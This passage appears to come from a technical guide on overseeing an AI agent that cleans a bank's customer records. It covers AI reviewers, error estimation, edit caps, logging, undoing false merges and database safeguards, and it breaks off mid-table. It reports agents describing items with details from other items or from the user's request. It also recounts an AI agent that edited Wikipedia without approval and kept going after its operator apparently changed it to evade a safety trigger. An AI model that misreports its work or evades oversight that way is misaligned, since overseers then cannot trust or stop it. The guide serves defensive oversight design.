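All eleven searches together still missed 1,350 matches. Winkler estimates that a set of searches typically misses 0.5 to 2 percent of matches in very good files on people, about 10 percent in poorer ones and sometimes over 60 percent in lists of businesses. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, reports an even harder case among US government suppliers, where seven search methods together found only 6.8 percent of the links between parent companies and subsidiaries whose names had no distinctive word in common. These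 links connect related companies rather than duplicate records, but duplicates of a supplier that has changed its name and address could be just as hard to find.

An independent identifier, such as a tax number, can reveal matches that names and addresses don't. In Pavani and colleagues' test on voter records, looking up exact identifiers recovered seven true pairs that several similarity searches had missed. The bank could also hide the tax numbers from the agent and use them afterwards to check which records the agent failed to join.

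This check covers only customers whose number is on file in both records. In Lauren and colleagues' South African data, only about 15 percent of records had a national identity number, and the researchers had to correct their results because those records weren't typical of the rest. A mistyped number can also hide a match or suggest a false one.

A third way is to run a second matcher and review the pairs on which the two disagree. McVeigh, Spahn and Murray did this with California voter registers in *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019). They separated the matches that both programs found from those that only one found, then labelled pairs by hand as true, false or impossible to determine. If the bank does the same, every true match that only the second program found is one the agent missed. Two programs that rely on the same fields will often miss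 the same pairs, so the second should use different evidence where possible.

### Estimating what every search missed

The overlap between two searches gives an estimate of how many matches neither has found. Statistics offices use the same calculation to estimate a population from two lists. Suppose a search by surname finds 800 true matches, a search by phone number finds 700, and 600 are in both. The estimated total is 800 × 700 / 600, or about 933. The two searches found 900 different matches, so about 33 are still missing.

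The estimate assumes that a match missed by one search is no more likely than any other match to be missed by the second. In practice, a record with one typing error often has several, so both searches tend to miss the same people. If the true total were 1,000, the searches would have missed 100 matches instead of the estimated 33.

Winkler checked the method against the known census matches, using five searches and a model that allowed for some of this dependence. The model estimated that the searches had missed 4,540 matches, but the true number was 1,966. A bank could therefore use the method to find out whether it is missing about 1 percent of matches or 20 percent, but not to compare two agents with nearly equal recall. Dasylva and Goussanou propose a model that needs neither manual review nor independent searches, but it assumes that each file has few duplicates, which is rarely true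 of a customer database that needs cleaning.

Some matches are impossible to find from the records alone. The hardest to find in Winkler's data were children whose records had different surnames in the two files, no birth date in one and no street address in the other. Binette and colleagues suggest surveying inventors to check the reviewers' work. The bank could ask a random sample of customers for their former names and addresses, then search for the accounts its reviewers missed.

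## Checking edits with AI reviewers and the agent's own reports

People can review a few thousand of the bank's 10 million edits, while a second AI model could read all of them. The bank also has the agent's own report of its work and can run an ordinary program that compares the database before and after each job.

Suppose the agent reports that it merged 412 duplicate pairs and changed nothing else. The program finds 412 merges and nine changed birth dates. Because it compares every field and gives the same answer each time, it shows what the agent changed, but it can't determine whether the changes were right. If one of the 412 pairs is the Okafor twins, the program will list their merge with the others, and somebody still has to weigh the evidence about the two men.

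The agent's report can give reasons for an edit, which a comparison of the data can't. But the report can be wrong even when the edit is correct.

### Agents that pick one item and describe another

Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, studied agents that choose an item and then give it details that the item's data don't support. Some of these details come from another item the agent looked at, and others come from the user's request. For example, a shopper asks for waterproof boots, and the agent picks a pair whose listing doesn't mention water and tells her they are waterproof. The agent may also contradict the item's data. Zhu and colleagues call all of these phantom merges, but they exclude invented details that have no traceable source and contradict nothing.

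They tested four open-weight models on shopping tasks and on customer service for an airline, a telecom company and a retailer. The table gives the share of runs with at least one phantom merge:

| Domain | Mixtral-8x7B | Gemma-4-31B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 33.0% | 41.7% | 26.8% | 46.8% |
| Telecom | 11.7% | 0.6% | 27.4% | 54.1% |
| Airline | 34.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 18.6% |
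| Retail | 16.5% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The shopping rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, because Zhu and colleagues chose runs likely to show the fault. In most of the shopping cases (63 to 96 percent, depending on the model), the agent repeated the user's request as fact. The telecom results are closer to the bank's problem, because every phantom merge by Qwen and Llama used data from another item, much as an agent might describe one customer with another's details.

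Even among the shopping runs in which the agent did what the user asked, 30 to 56 percent contained a phantom merge. Similarly, an agent could merge the right two records and then note that the customer had confirmed her new address by phone, when a different customer had called. A reviewer checking the merge would find nothing wrong, and a clerk might later rely on the note.

People labelled the shopping runs. GPT-5.6 Astra labelled the runs in the other domains in two separate passes, and people audited 50 of them for each model and domain. Twelve of the 16 rates therefore depend largely on an AI's judgement. Zhu and colleagues report that no disagreements remained in the audited runs after they reconciled the labels, but that doesn't show how often the AI's initial labels were wrong.

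### Detecting and correcting phantom merges

Their detector reads the agent's internal state just before it writes a detail. A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, estimates the probability p that the detail is a phantom merge. A second calculation approximates the rest of the model's processing and estimates π, the probability it gives to words connected with the attribute in question, such as price or colour. The risk score is

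log(p / (1 − p)) + log π.

On 274 shopping statements, 156 of them phantom merges, the combined score had an AUC of 0.962, compared with 0.888 for the classifier alone and 0.894 for the second calculation alone. Language models that Zhu and colleagues asked to verify the statements had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.79. The combined score did best on shopping. In the telecom, airline and retail domains, the classifier alone had AUCs of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.87 respectively.

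The detector's flags would be less reliable where phantom merges are rare. At a setting that caught about 92 percent of them, 90.5 percent of the detector's flags were right, but more than half of the test statements were phantom merges. The same setting flagged about 13 percent of the correct statements. If only 1 percent of an agent's statements were wrong, about 93 percent of the flags would be false alarms. The detector also needs access to the model's internal state, which a bank that rents a closed model doesn't have.

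Zhu and colleagues then replaced flagged details with the chosen item's own data, or deleted them if no suitable data existed. The share of shopping runs with a phantom merge fell from 51.4 to 6.2 percent, and the answers contained about 81 percent as many statements as before. However, they counted the remaining faults with the same detector and some spot checks by hand, so the 6.2 percent leaves out most of the faults the detector misses. In telecom, where the right value was often unavailable, deleting details worked much better than replacing them.

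A bank can avoid part of the problem without a detector by having a program fill in the facts of each report from the database log, including the record number, the field, and the old and new values. The agent then writes only its reasons, which reviewers treat as claims to check.

### How well AI reviewers judge pairs of records

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison between language models and professional reviewers. OpenSanctions combines lists of sanctioned people and companies, and its full-time analysts decide which entries refer to the same person or company. The researchers released 755,540 labelled pairs of entries and tested models on samples of up to 10,000 pairs. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 99.0 percent, compared with 91.3 percent for the rule-based matcher OpenSanctions had been using.

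The models did better than the rule-based matcher on pairs like the two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The men have different national ID numbers and different fathers, but the matcher gave them a score of 0.98.

The F1 scores make the task look easier than it is. About 77 percent of the pairs were matches, so a program that always answered "match" would get an F1 score of 87 percent. A third of the pairs were matches that the software had recorded automatically when analysts merged two related entries. The false-match rates are more informative. GPT-4o wrongly matched about 4 percent of the pairs that were different entities, and the rule-based matcher, which OpenSanctions had set to catch every possible match, wrongly matched 62 percent.

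GPT-4o also rejected 0.9 percent of the true matches. If it were equally accurate on an agent's merges, and 0.5 percent of those were wrong, it would catch nearly all the false merges, but about two-thirds of the merges it flagged would be correct. It would probably catch fewer in practice, since an agent's false merges are pairs that one model has already judged wrongly. The test also can't show whether a model is better than the analysts, because every disagreement with them is counted as the model's mistake.

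An AI reviewer's decisions also depend on its instructions. The researchers' standard prompt told models to treat two records as the same entity unless they found a contradiction. A reviewer with that prompt could easily approve the Okafor merge, because moving house would explain the different postcodes.

On easier data, a language model may add little to a simple rule. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,194 pairs of product listings. Its F1 was 0.948, compared with 0.950 for a rule that counted shared words. Shrestha then told the model to give more weight to product codes. In a small trial, this fixed 28 of 67 earlier errors and broke only one of 50 other answers, but on the full set F1 fell to 0.914. A bank should therefore test any change to an AI reviewer's instructions on a large random sample, not just on the mistakes that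 prompted the change.

### Hiding the agent's decision from the reviewer

A bank can ask an AI reviewer whether the agent's merge was justified, or show the reviewer the two original records and ask whether they match. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) compared these approaches on entries from pairs of large databases, such as Wikidata and DBpedia. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, scored a matching program's decisions from 0 to 10.

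When the models could see the decision, their AUC for telling correct decisions from wrong ones ranged from 0.12 to 0.87. An AUC below 0.5 means wrong decisions tended to score higher than correct ones. Telling the models to reason through the evidence in eight steps did not solve the problem. When the models judged the match without seeing the decision, AUC was 0.93 to 0.95 on medical terms and as high as 1.00 elsewhere, but it was poor in some tests with nearly identical names.

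Ravideshik and Kejriwal acknowledge that some of this improvement may come from the change of question. The non-matching pairs were also random, so most were easy to recognise. In a separate test on 102 pairs, the same models agreed closely with the two researchers (0.74 to 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which is hard to reconcile with the worst AUC figures. The harm from showing the decision is therefore uncertain, but hiding it takes almost no extra work, because the AI reviewer can judge the original records and a program can compare its answer with what the agent did.

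For edits to long text, hiding the decision from the reviewer is not enough, because the reviewer still has to compare two versions. In Microsoft's DELEGATE-52 test, GPT-5.4's ratings poorly reflected how damaged a document was.

### When the reviewer has an incomplete register

An AI reviewer might do better with an official source, such as a register of companies. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps an index of which documents have replaced which. They wrote 48 answers that each cited a replaced document. They then gave four AI judges the title, date and abstract of both the old document and its successor, with any sentence about the replacement removed.

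When the judges had a correct entry from the index, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple index lookup catches all 48, so the judges did no better than the lookup on these faults.

Shah and colleagues then removed half of the replacements from the index, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The lookup now missed all 24. These are the numbers that each judge caught:

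| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete index | With the index and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With the incomplete index, GPT-5.5 and Claude each caught 33 of the 48 faults, Gemini caught 25, and Gemma caught 23, compared with 24 for the lookup. Every judge caught more without the index, from 31 for Gemma to 46 for GPT-5.5. In most of the missed cases, the judge had the evidence but passed the answer without comment. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not restore the lost catches.

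The index did reduce false alarms. In 48 cases, a newer document updated an older one without replacing it. Judges working only from the documents wrongly flagged six to nine of these cases. With the index, they flagged zero to four. For the three judges that the warning helped, it also brought back most of these false alarms.

A bank can get more from the register and the AI reviewer by using them separately. Ordinary software checks the register, the AI reviewer judges the records without seeing the result, and people resolve any conflicts. In this experiment, the register lookup would have caught 24 faults and Gemini or GPT-5.5 another 23, for a total of 47 out of 48. People would have had to do extra work on the false alarms. The test covered a small number of cases involving one kind of document, and successors often repeated much of the old abstract, so changes in company records may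 be harder to spot.

### Why two checks can miss the same errors

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 wrong edits, and two reviewers each miss 10 percent of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer misses 10 percent of the 100 that got past the first, which leaves 10 errors. If both find the same edits hard to judge, the second may miss nearly all of those 100.

For two reviewers that each miss a share m of the errors, the share that both miss is

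m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical.

| Correlation | Wrong edits missed by both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.21 | 29 |
| 0.56 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), a study in which AI judges chose the better of two answers. Among ten judges built from small open-weight models, errors had an average correlation of 0.21. Among GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, the correlation was 0.56. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Correlations for record matching could be higher or lower.

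Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The ten small judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the three stronger judges to about 1.4. If three AI reviewers judge the same 1,000 edits, the bank therefore shouldn't treat their 3,000 votes as 3,000 separate pieces of evidence. In some of the study's comparisons, that mistake produced a statistically significant result up to 28 percent of the time when a proper test found none.

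Other studies have found the same pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge.

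Even a language model and a simple rule can fail on the same records. In Shrestha's test, GPT-4o-mini got 108 pairs wrong and the word-counting rule got 105 wrong. They were both wrong on 41 pairs, compared with about five if their errors had been independent. Using both was still worthwhile, because the rule was right on 67 of the pairs the model got wrong. Asking the same model again was much less useful. GPT-4o-mini gave identical answers in all five runs on 99 percent of 200 pairs, and a majority vote raised F1 by only 0.005.

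Using different kinds of model as reviewers can help. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors by a leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But the three models from different companies reached 93.3 percent on their own. A weaker reviewer may therefore be more useful for flagging extra edits for people to check than for voting.

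Switching to a different model doesn't help if the reviewer lacks the evidence it needs. As with human reviewers, one AI reviewer with the Okafors' identity documents could do better than several with only their two records.

### Correcting the AI's count with human reviews

The bank can still use an AI reviewer with unknown blind spots to estimate how many edits are wrong. The AI judges every edit, people judge a random sample, and the bank uses the differences between them to correct the AI's total. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimated error rate is

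(1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ).

The first sum covers all N edits, and fᵢ is 1 if the AI flags edit i as wrong and 0 otherwise. The second covers the n edits that people reviewed, and yⱼ is 1 if they found edit j wrong and 0 otherwise. The first term is the share of edits the AI flags as wrong, and the second estimates how far that share is from the true error rate.

Suppose an agent has filled in 1 million missing values, and the AI flags 30,000 of them, or 3 percent. People check 2,000 at random without seeing the AI's answers:

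| | People: wrong | People: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| AI passed | 12 | 1,932 | 1,944 |
| Total | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

People found 60 errors where the AI had flagged 56 edits, so the correction is (60 − 56) / 2,000, or 0.2 percentage points. The corrected rate is 3.2 percent, or about 32,000 wrong values.

The human sample alone would give an estimate of 3.0 percent, with a margin of error of 0.75 points. The combined estimate has a margin of 0.44 points, because the only remaining uncertainty is how often people and the AI disagree, and they disagreed on 20 edits. Without the AI, people would have to review about 5,800 edits to get the same precision.

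The sample has to include edits that the AI approved. Here 12 of the 60 errors were in approved edits, which suggests that about 6,000 of the 970,000 approved edits contain wrong values. If people checked only the flagged edits, they would find the false alarms but none of these errors.

The gain depends on how rare errors are. Among the bank's 10 million edits, only 0.47 percent were wrong. An AI reviewer with the same skill, which catches 80 percent of errors and flags 0.4 percent of good edits, would raise more false alarms than there are missed errors to find. The simple correction would then be slightly less precise than the human sample alone. The bank can fix this by giving the AI less weight:

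human error rate + λ × (AI's rate for all edits − AI's rate in the sample).

With λ = 1, this is the same formula as before, and with λ = 0 it ignores the AI. The best λ is the covariance of the human and AI answers divided by the variance of the AI's answers. Here it is about 0.48, and the AI then helps as much as about 60 percent more human reviews would. The bank can estimate λ from the sample if the sample contains enough errors.

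A blind spot in the AI makes the corrected estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the sample is random and people judge it correctly. If people miss the same errors as the AI, the estimate is biased because neither part of the formula counts them.

The correction also applies only to the agent and reviewer that produced the answers. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They advise calibrating each combination of model and judge against true answers. If the bank replaces its agent or its AI reviewer, people need to check a new random sample.

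## Limiting, logging and undoing edits

Even with people checking samples and an AI reviewer, some of the agent's wrong edits will go live. The harm depends on how many records the agent can change before someone notices, and on whether the bank can restore the previous versions.

### Holding edits back

An agent can do less damage if it writes to a staging area, where proposed edits wait until a person or a program publishes them. Ataccama's drafts work this way, and so does MusicBrainz, a music database that volunteers maintain. Many changes there stay open while other users vote on them, but additions and minor corrections, such as fixing capital letters, usually take effect at once. MusicBrainz's *Code of Conduct for Bots* discourages users from approving a bot's edit unless they know it is correct. Anyone can enter a rejected edit again, but reverting an accepted one, especially a merge,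 is much harder.

A proposal can go out of date while it waits. Suppose the agent proposes the Okafor merge on Monday, and on Tuesday one twin gives his branch a tax number that differs from his brother's. If the bank publishes the merge on Wednesday, it ignores its best evidence that the twins are two people. The software should therefore save the version number of both records with the proposal, and refuse to publish if either record has changed. OpenStreetMap's *Automated Edits code of conduct*, which covers bots on a world map built by volunteers, similarly requires operators to work from current data so that they never overwrite something another user has just modified.

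For a large job, the agent can work on a branch, an isolated version of the whole database. Staff can then compare the branch with the live data before they publish it. Ang and colleagues tested five database systems on tasks that create and compare many branches, and none completed the benchmark. One system, Neon, finished 3 percent of the steps in a 1,000-step test. But these tests simulate agents that try out hundreds or thousands of alternatives. A bank needs far fewer branches if it creates one for each night's clean-up.

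### How fast an agent may write

In 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy set a norm of at most 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, or 28,800 a day. MusicBrainz allows bots 1,000 a day, so that users who want to check every edit can. It also blocks any bot with more than 2,500 edits waiting for votes.

A speed limit alone doesn't prevent much damage. In *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), from Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, an editor describes waking up to find that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. That is about eight a minute, so a limit of 20 a minute would not have slowed it.

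A bank can work out an hourly cap on edits from how long it takes to notice a failure and how many records it could repair by hand. Suppose staff usually spot a bad batch within eight hours and could repair 2,000 records. The agent should then change at most 250 records an hour. At that rate, 10 million edits would take more than four years. To finish in one year, the agent would have to make about 1,140 edits an hour, and staff would have to notice a failure within an hour and three-quarters.

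Faster detection is therefore worth more to the bank than a stricter cap. The cap should also count changed records instead of commands, because one command can change thousands. Merges should have a lower cap than format corrections, which a program can easily reverse.

### Stopping an agent automatically

Software could stop the agent without waiting for a person when a failure is obvious, such as when a command would change far more records than planned, a cluster grows implausibly large, or a random sample puts the error rate above the bank's limit. Another warning sign is that people keep undoing the agent's work. The EditGroups tool for Wikidata, the database of facts that Wikipedia draws on, counts how many edits in each batch users have undone. EditGroups' *Reverting batches* explains that a high count suggests the whole batch may need undoing.

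An agent's overseers should be able to stop it even if it ignores their commands. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an AI agent that edited Wikipedia without approval in March 2026. An editor posted a string of text designed to trigger safety features in models like the one behind the agent, and the agent stopped posting. When another editor tried this later, it didn't work, apparently because the agent's operator had changed its code. Blocking the account stopped the agent from editing articles. A bank should likewise be able to withdraw its agent's write permission in the database itself.

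The case also shows that rules written for fast bots can miss slower agents. According to The Wikipedian, the agent edited at a human pace, so its speed didn't reveal it (although Gizmodo quotes the agent as saying it had been "editing at scale"). Wikipedia requires every bot to have its own clearly named account. A bank that requires the same of its agents can find their edits however slowly they work, which is much harder if an agent shares an employee's login.

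### Trials before wider permission

Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced users, approves bots one task at a time. The operator describes the task, other users comment, and the group usually allows a short trial. The operator must review the trial edits and repair any mistakes. Wikidata also requires approval for bots. OpenStreetMap asks operators to document and discuss an automated edit first, start with a few changes, and seek approval again before widening the task. It doesn't give blanket approval for something as vague as fixing misspelled tags.

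In the 2008 discussion, another Wikipedia user said that trials typically covered 50 or 100 edits. By the 3/n rule, 100 error-free edits rule out only error rates above about 3 percent. A trial of that size will expose a badly broken bot, but it is too small to justify letting an agent merge customer records unsupervised.

The bank could start with an agent that only proposes edits, and have people decide each case without seeing the agent's proposal. If the agent's error rate is acceptable, it can publish one type of edit under a low cap. The bank can raise the cap after 300 clean reviews, and again after 3,000, if it set those numbers in advance. The agent should go back into a trial after any change of model or prompt. Wikipedia lets operators make small changes to an approved bot without much discussion, which is too lenient for an AI agent.

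Some tasks may be unsuitable for unsupervised agents. Wikipedia generally forbids unsupervised bots from making "context-sensitive changes", including spelling corrections. In an example from OpenStreetMap, a playground tag of "swingy" may look like a misspelling of "swing", but the mapper may have meant "springy", a toy that rocks on a spring. Deciding whether two records named Okafor refer to the same man depends on context much more than correcting spelling does.

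Wikipedia makes exceptions, such as when the community has accepted a false positive rate for a bot that removes vandalism. A bank could use the same principle to decide which merges an agent may make alone, but it would have to measure the error rate first.

### Undoing a million edits

Wikimedia Commons, a library of freely usable media files, once had a tool that suggested tags for images and let users add them. After an evaluation of the edits, the Wikimedia Foundation shut the tool down, and the community decided to remove its tags. Wikimedia Commons' *Mass revert computer-aided tagging* gives the results:

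| What happened | Edits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bot removed the tag | 1,291,250 | 86.7% |
| Tag was already gone | 86,068 | 5.8% |
| User was exempt | 70,121 | 4.7% |
| Edit was no longer available, mostly because the file had been deleted | 41,533 | 2.8% |
| All edits | 1,488,983 | |

Only 12 edits fell outside these groups. The bot could revert the edits in bulk because each had added a single tag, which it could remove without touching anything else. It also removed correct tags, and users who wanted one back had to restore it themselves. Before the mass revert, fewer than 6 percent of the tags had disappeared, so ordinary clean-up by users would have been very slow.

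Undoing edits is much harder when other people have built on them. EditGroups can't undo an edit if a later one conflicts with it, so it skips that edit and carries on with the batch. According to its documentation, this is acceptable because somebody has usually fixed the problem already. Skipping the edit is risky in a customer database, because the later edit may have come from someone who believed the false merge was correct. A repair program should send such conflicts to a person.

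Reverting edits in bulk also requires knowing which ones belong together. Bot authors are reluctant to add batch labels, according to a discussion on Phabricator, Wikimedia's task tracker for developers. The bank's database should reject any agent's edit that has no batch label.

Merges can also destroy the evidence of an error. Gone (2010), in *Automated Edits/Code of Conduct*, complained about OpenStreetMap users who merged duplicate map points across the United States. Where a road crossed a river, two points in the same place had shown other mappers that a bridge or ford was missing. The merge joined the road and the river at one point, which made the mistake hard to detect.

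### Rules that the database enforces

A database can reject some bad edits no matter how an agent makes them. Most databases can require a field to have a value, or forbid two rows in one table from sharing a customer number. Few can easily enforce rules that span several tables, and organisations usually put those rules in the application that staff use. An agent that sends commands straight to the database bypasses those rules.

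In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (October 2026), Kalumin and Deshpande tested whether AI models would apply such rules themselves. They used an invented university database with six unwritten rules. One was that no instructor may advise more than five students, and another was that nobody may share an email address with someone in a different table. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra each wrote five commands for each rule, and none of the 60 commands checked anything.

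The researchers then repeated the test with all the rules in the prompt:

| What the command did | Commands |
|---|---|
| Skipped the change without an error if it would break a rule | 40 |
| Checked the rule and raised an error | 15 |
| Checked nothing | 4 |
| Empty response | 1 |

The 40 commands kept bad data out, but they could fail without reporting an error. If an instructor already had five students, the database would change no rows, and an agent that didn't count the changed rows could wrongly tell the user that the new student had an adviser.

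Many of the checks could also fail when two agents work at once. If an instructor has four students, both agents may count four before either adds a fifth, and the instructor ends up with six. PostgreSQL, the database in this test, has a general setting that prevents this, but only one of the 60 commands used it. Kalumin and Deshpande read the commands but didn't run them, so these are potential failures. They propose that the database enforce the rules, and they built a PostgreSQL extension that does so for several rules that span tables.

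Ang and colleagues also propose rules about where data comes from. For example, a database could accept an expense only if it derives from a real receipt. A similar rule for customer records would block many of the guessed values that agents put in empty fields. Asking an AI model to enforce such rules is less reliable. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether 13 database queries broke a simple rule, their F1 score was only 0.4.

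None of these rules would stop the Okafor merge, because every value in the merged record is valid and comes from a genuine source. A ban on merging records with different tax numbers would help only if both numbers were on file. Some rules make a false merge more likely. If the twins share a landline and the database forbids two customers from having the same phone number, an agent can clear the resulting error by merging their records.

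### What to put in the log

To undo a merge, the bank needs to know exactly what the agent changed. A usable log entry for the Okafors might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Edit and batch | Edit 48213, batch 611 |
| Time and account | 9 June, 02:14, agent account 3, no human approval |
| Records | 1182 (kept) and 2047 (closed), with their version numbers |
| Old values | Complete copies of both records |
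| New values | Every field of the joint record, and which record it came from |
| Attached items | The accounts, loans and letters that belonged to each record |
| Evidence | Surname and birth date agree, postcode differs, no identity document checked |
| Score and threshold | Match probability 0.97, merge above 0.95 |
| Versions | Model, prompt, matching rules and tools |
| Recipients | Marketing platform, credit bureau |

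The bank can restore the record from the old values and use the other logged items to find similar mistakes. If a prompt introduced on 8 June caused the false merge, staff can search for every other edit made with that prompt. If the missing identity check caused it, they can look for other merges based on the same evidence. The log should also include rejected merges, since the customer records don't show when a merge was wrongly rejected.

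As with the agent's reports, the facts in the log should come from the database and only the reasons from the agent. The agent must not be able to alter the log. At 2 kilobytes per entry, a log of 10 million edits would take about 20 gigabytes, so storage costs don't justify keeping less.

### Legal duties

Some organisations have to keep earlier values by law. Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations applies to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration requires, such as records of how a company made a drug. These records must have secure, computer-generated audit trails that show when someone created, changed or deleted a record. A change must not obscure the earlier information, and the company has to keep the trail at least as long as the record. An agent that overwrites a batch number without saving the old one would therefore put the company in breach,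 even if the new number is right.

Article 16 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. Under Article 19, the organisation must also pass the correction on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and must tell the person who those recipients are if asked. The bank therefore needs the list of recipients in its log to meet these duties, as well as to find stale copies.

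The GDPR also limits how long organisations may keep personal data, which includes the old addresses in a log. The bank should decide how long it needs each entry for repairing mistakes, restrict who can read the log, and delete entries when that period ends, unless another law requires it to keep them.

### Separating the Okafors again

Suppose one twin complains six months after the merge, and the bank confirms that there are two men. Restoring the old records is only part of the repair:

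1. Pause automatic decisions on the joint record, including loan decisions and further merges.
2. Restore both original records from the log, with their old customer numbers.
3. Return the accounts and letters that belonged to each twin before the merge.
4. Go through everything added since the merge and decide whose it is.
5. Find later edits that relied on the joint record, and review them too.
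6. Mark the two records as different people, so that no agent merges them again.
7. Send corrections to every system and organisation that received the joint record.

The fourth step usually requires the most judgement. The bank might find these entries:

| Added since the merge | Evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Loan application | Copy of the first twin's passport | Move it to the first twin |
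| Complaint about a card | Card number issued to the second twin before the merge | Move it to the second twin |
| New phone number | The caller gave only a surname and birth date | Attach it to neither record and ask both men |
| Refusal of credit | Based on both men's debts | Reassess both |

The phone number may belong to either twin or to both. If the software leaves it on the surviving record by default, that is another guess, and the bank could text one man's security codes to his brother. The bank should keep such entries in a separate holding area until someone finds out whose they are. Some entries, such as a note from a branch visit that neither man remembers, may stay there permanently.

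The fifth step matters because the agent may have added other records to the joint record after the merge. If it added a third record because the address matched the second twin's, that record may belong with him or with somebody else, and nobody can tell which from the original merge alone.

The sixth step prevents the mistake from coming back. MusicBrainz's *Bots / Blacklist* explains that a well-designed bot remembers its rejected edits, but another author's bot may repeat them. MusicBrainz therefore keeps blacklists that protect entries from certain bot edits. The bank's list should likewise apply to every agent and matching program. Finally, staff can check that each entry in the joint record has gone to one twin or to the holding area, and that the two debts still add up to the joint total.

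Delay makes this work take much longer. Suppose the bank has 2,000 false merges, and each joint record gains three new entries in six months. Staff then have 6,000 entries to sort, which takes 1,000 hours at ten minutes each. If the bank had noticed after a week, staff would have had about 230 entries to sort, which takes less than 40 hours.

### What FHIR offers

Hospitals have to separate patients' records in the same way. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, lets one patient record link to another in four ways. The link can show that the first record replaces the second, that the second has replaced the first, that the second is the main record, or that both are about the same patient and remain in use.

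The standard's fifth release, from 2023, also includes a draft operation for merging two patient records. A hospital can preview the merge before changing anything. After the merge, the old record is inactive and links to the one that replaced it. The release has no operation to undo a merge. Staff can remove the link and reactivate the old record, but the hospital's own software has to work out which test results to move back.

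FHIR provides some of what is needed to undo a merge. It has a standard format for recording who changed a record and why, and servers can keep earlier versions of every record, although the standard doesn't require them to. A hospital that buys a FHIR system should therefore ask for a demonstration of an unmerge, including one with test results added after the merge. When staff only need to see both charts together, linking two active records is safer than merging them, because removing the link restores the original arrangement.

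### Testing permissions and backups

Permissions and backups are the last protection if an agent sends a destructive command. The most thorough test of both is in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* by Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), who develop an open-source database tool. They filled databases with records from an invented shop and marked every 50th live record as protected. They counted a run as a permanent loss if a protected record was still missing or wrongly altered after they tried the database's own recovery methods.

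First, they wrote 22 mistakes as scripts and ran them without any AI model on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. One of the mistakes didn't apply to these databases, and some others didn't apply to SQLite, which left 80 combinations of mistake and database. With default settings and no backup, 68 of the 80 caused permanent loss.

They then tested two safeguards. One was a restricted account based on each vendor's advice, which could change and delete rows but not remove whole tables. The other was a filter that blocked commands matching dangerous patterns. These are the shares of damaging cases that each prevented, for five kinds of mistake:

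| Mistake | Cases | Restricted account | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing tables | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 100% | 67% |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 25% | 50% |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Running a test clean-up on live data | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The filter's perfect score on changed rows is weak evidence, because the same people wrote the filter and the mistakes in the same week. All six cases also changed every row in a table, which is easy to recognise. The restricted account's score of zero is more informative, because a record-editing agent must be able to change rows and the bank can't take that permission away.

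The vendors' minimum backups reversed all 68 losses. However, Kaya and colleagues made each backup just after loading the data, and nobody did any legitimate work between the backup and the mistake. A bank that restores last night's copy also loses today's correct edits, unless it can replay a log of changes up to the moment before the mistake. Restoring the whole database makes little sense for a false merge from six months ago, but the old backup can still supply the twins' original records if the edit log is incomplete.

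### Live agents on nine databases

The second part of the study had 9,468 runs, in which six small AI models worked on nine database systems. The tasks included ordinary edits and requests with hidden dangers, such as freeing disk space or cleaning up test data stored alongside live data. This table covers the four main models, with 432 runs for nearly every figure:

| Database | Any permanent loss, default account | Any permanent loss, restricted account | Original records lost, default account | Original records lost, restricted account |
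|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
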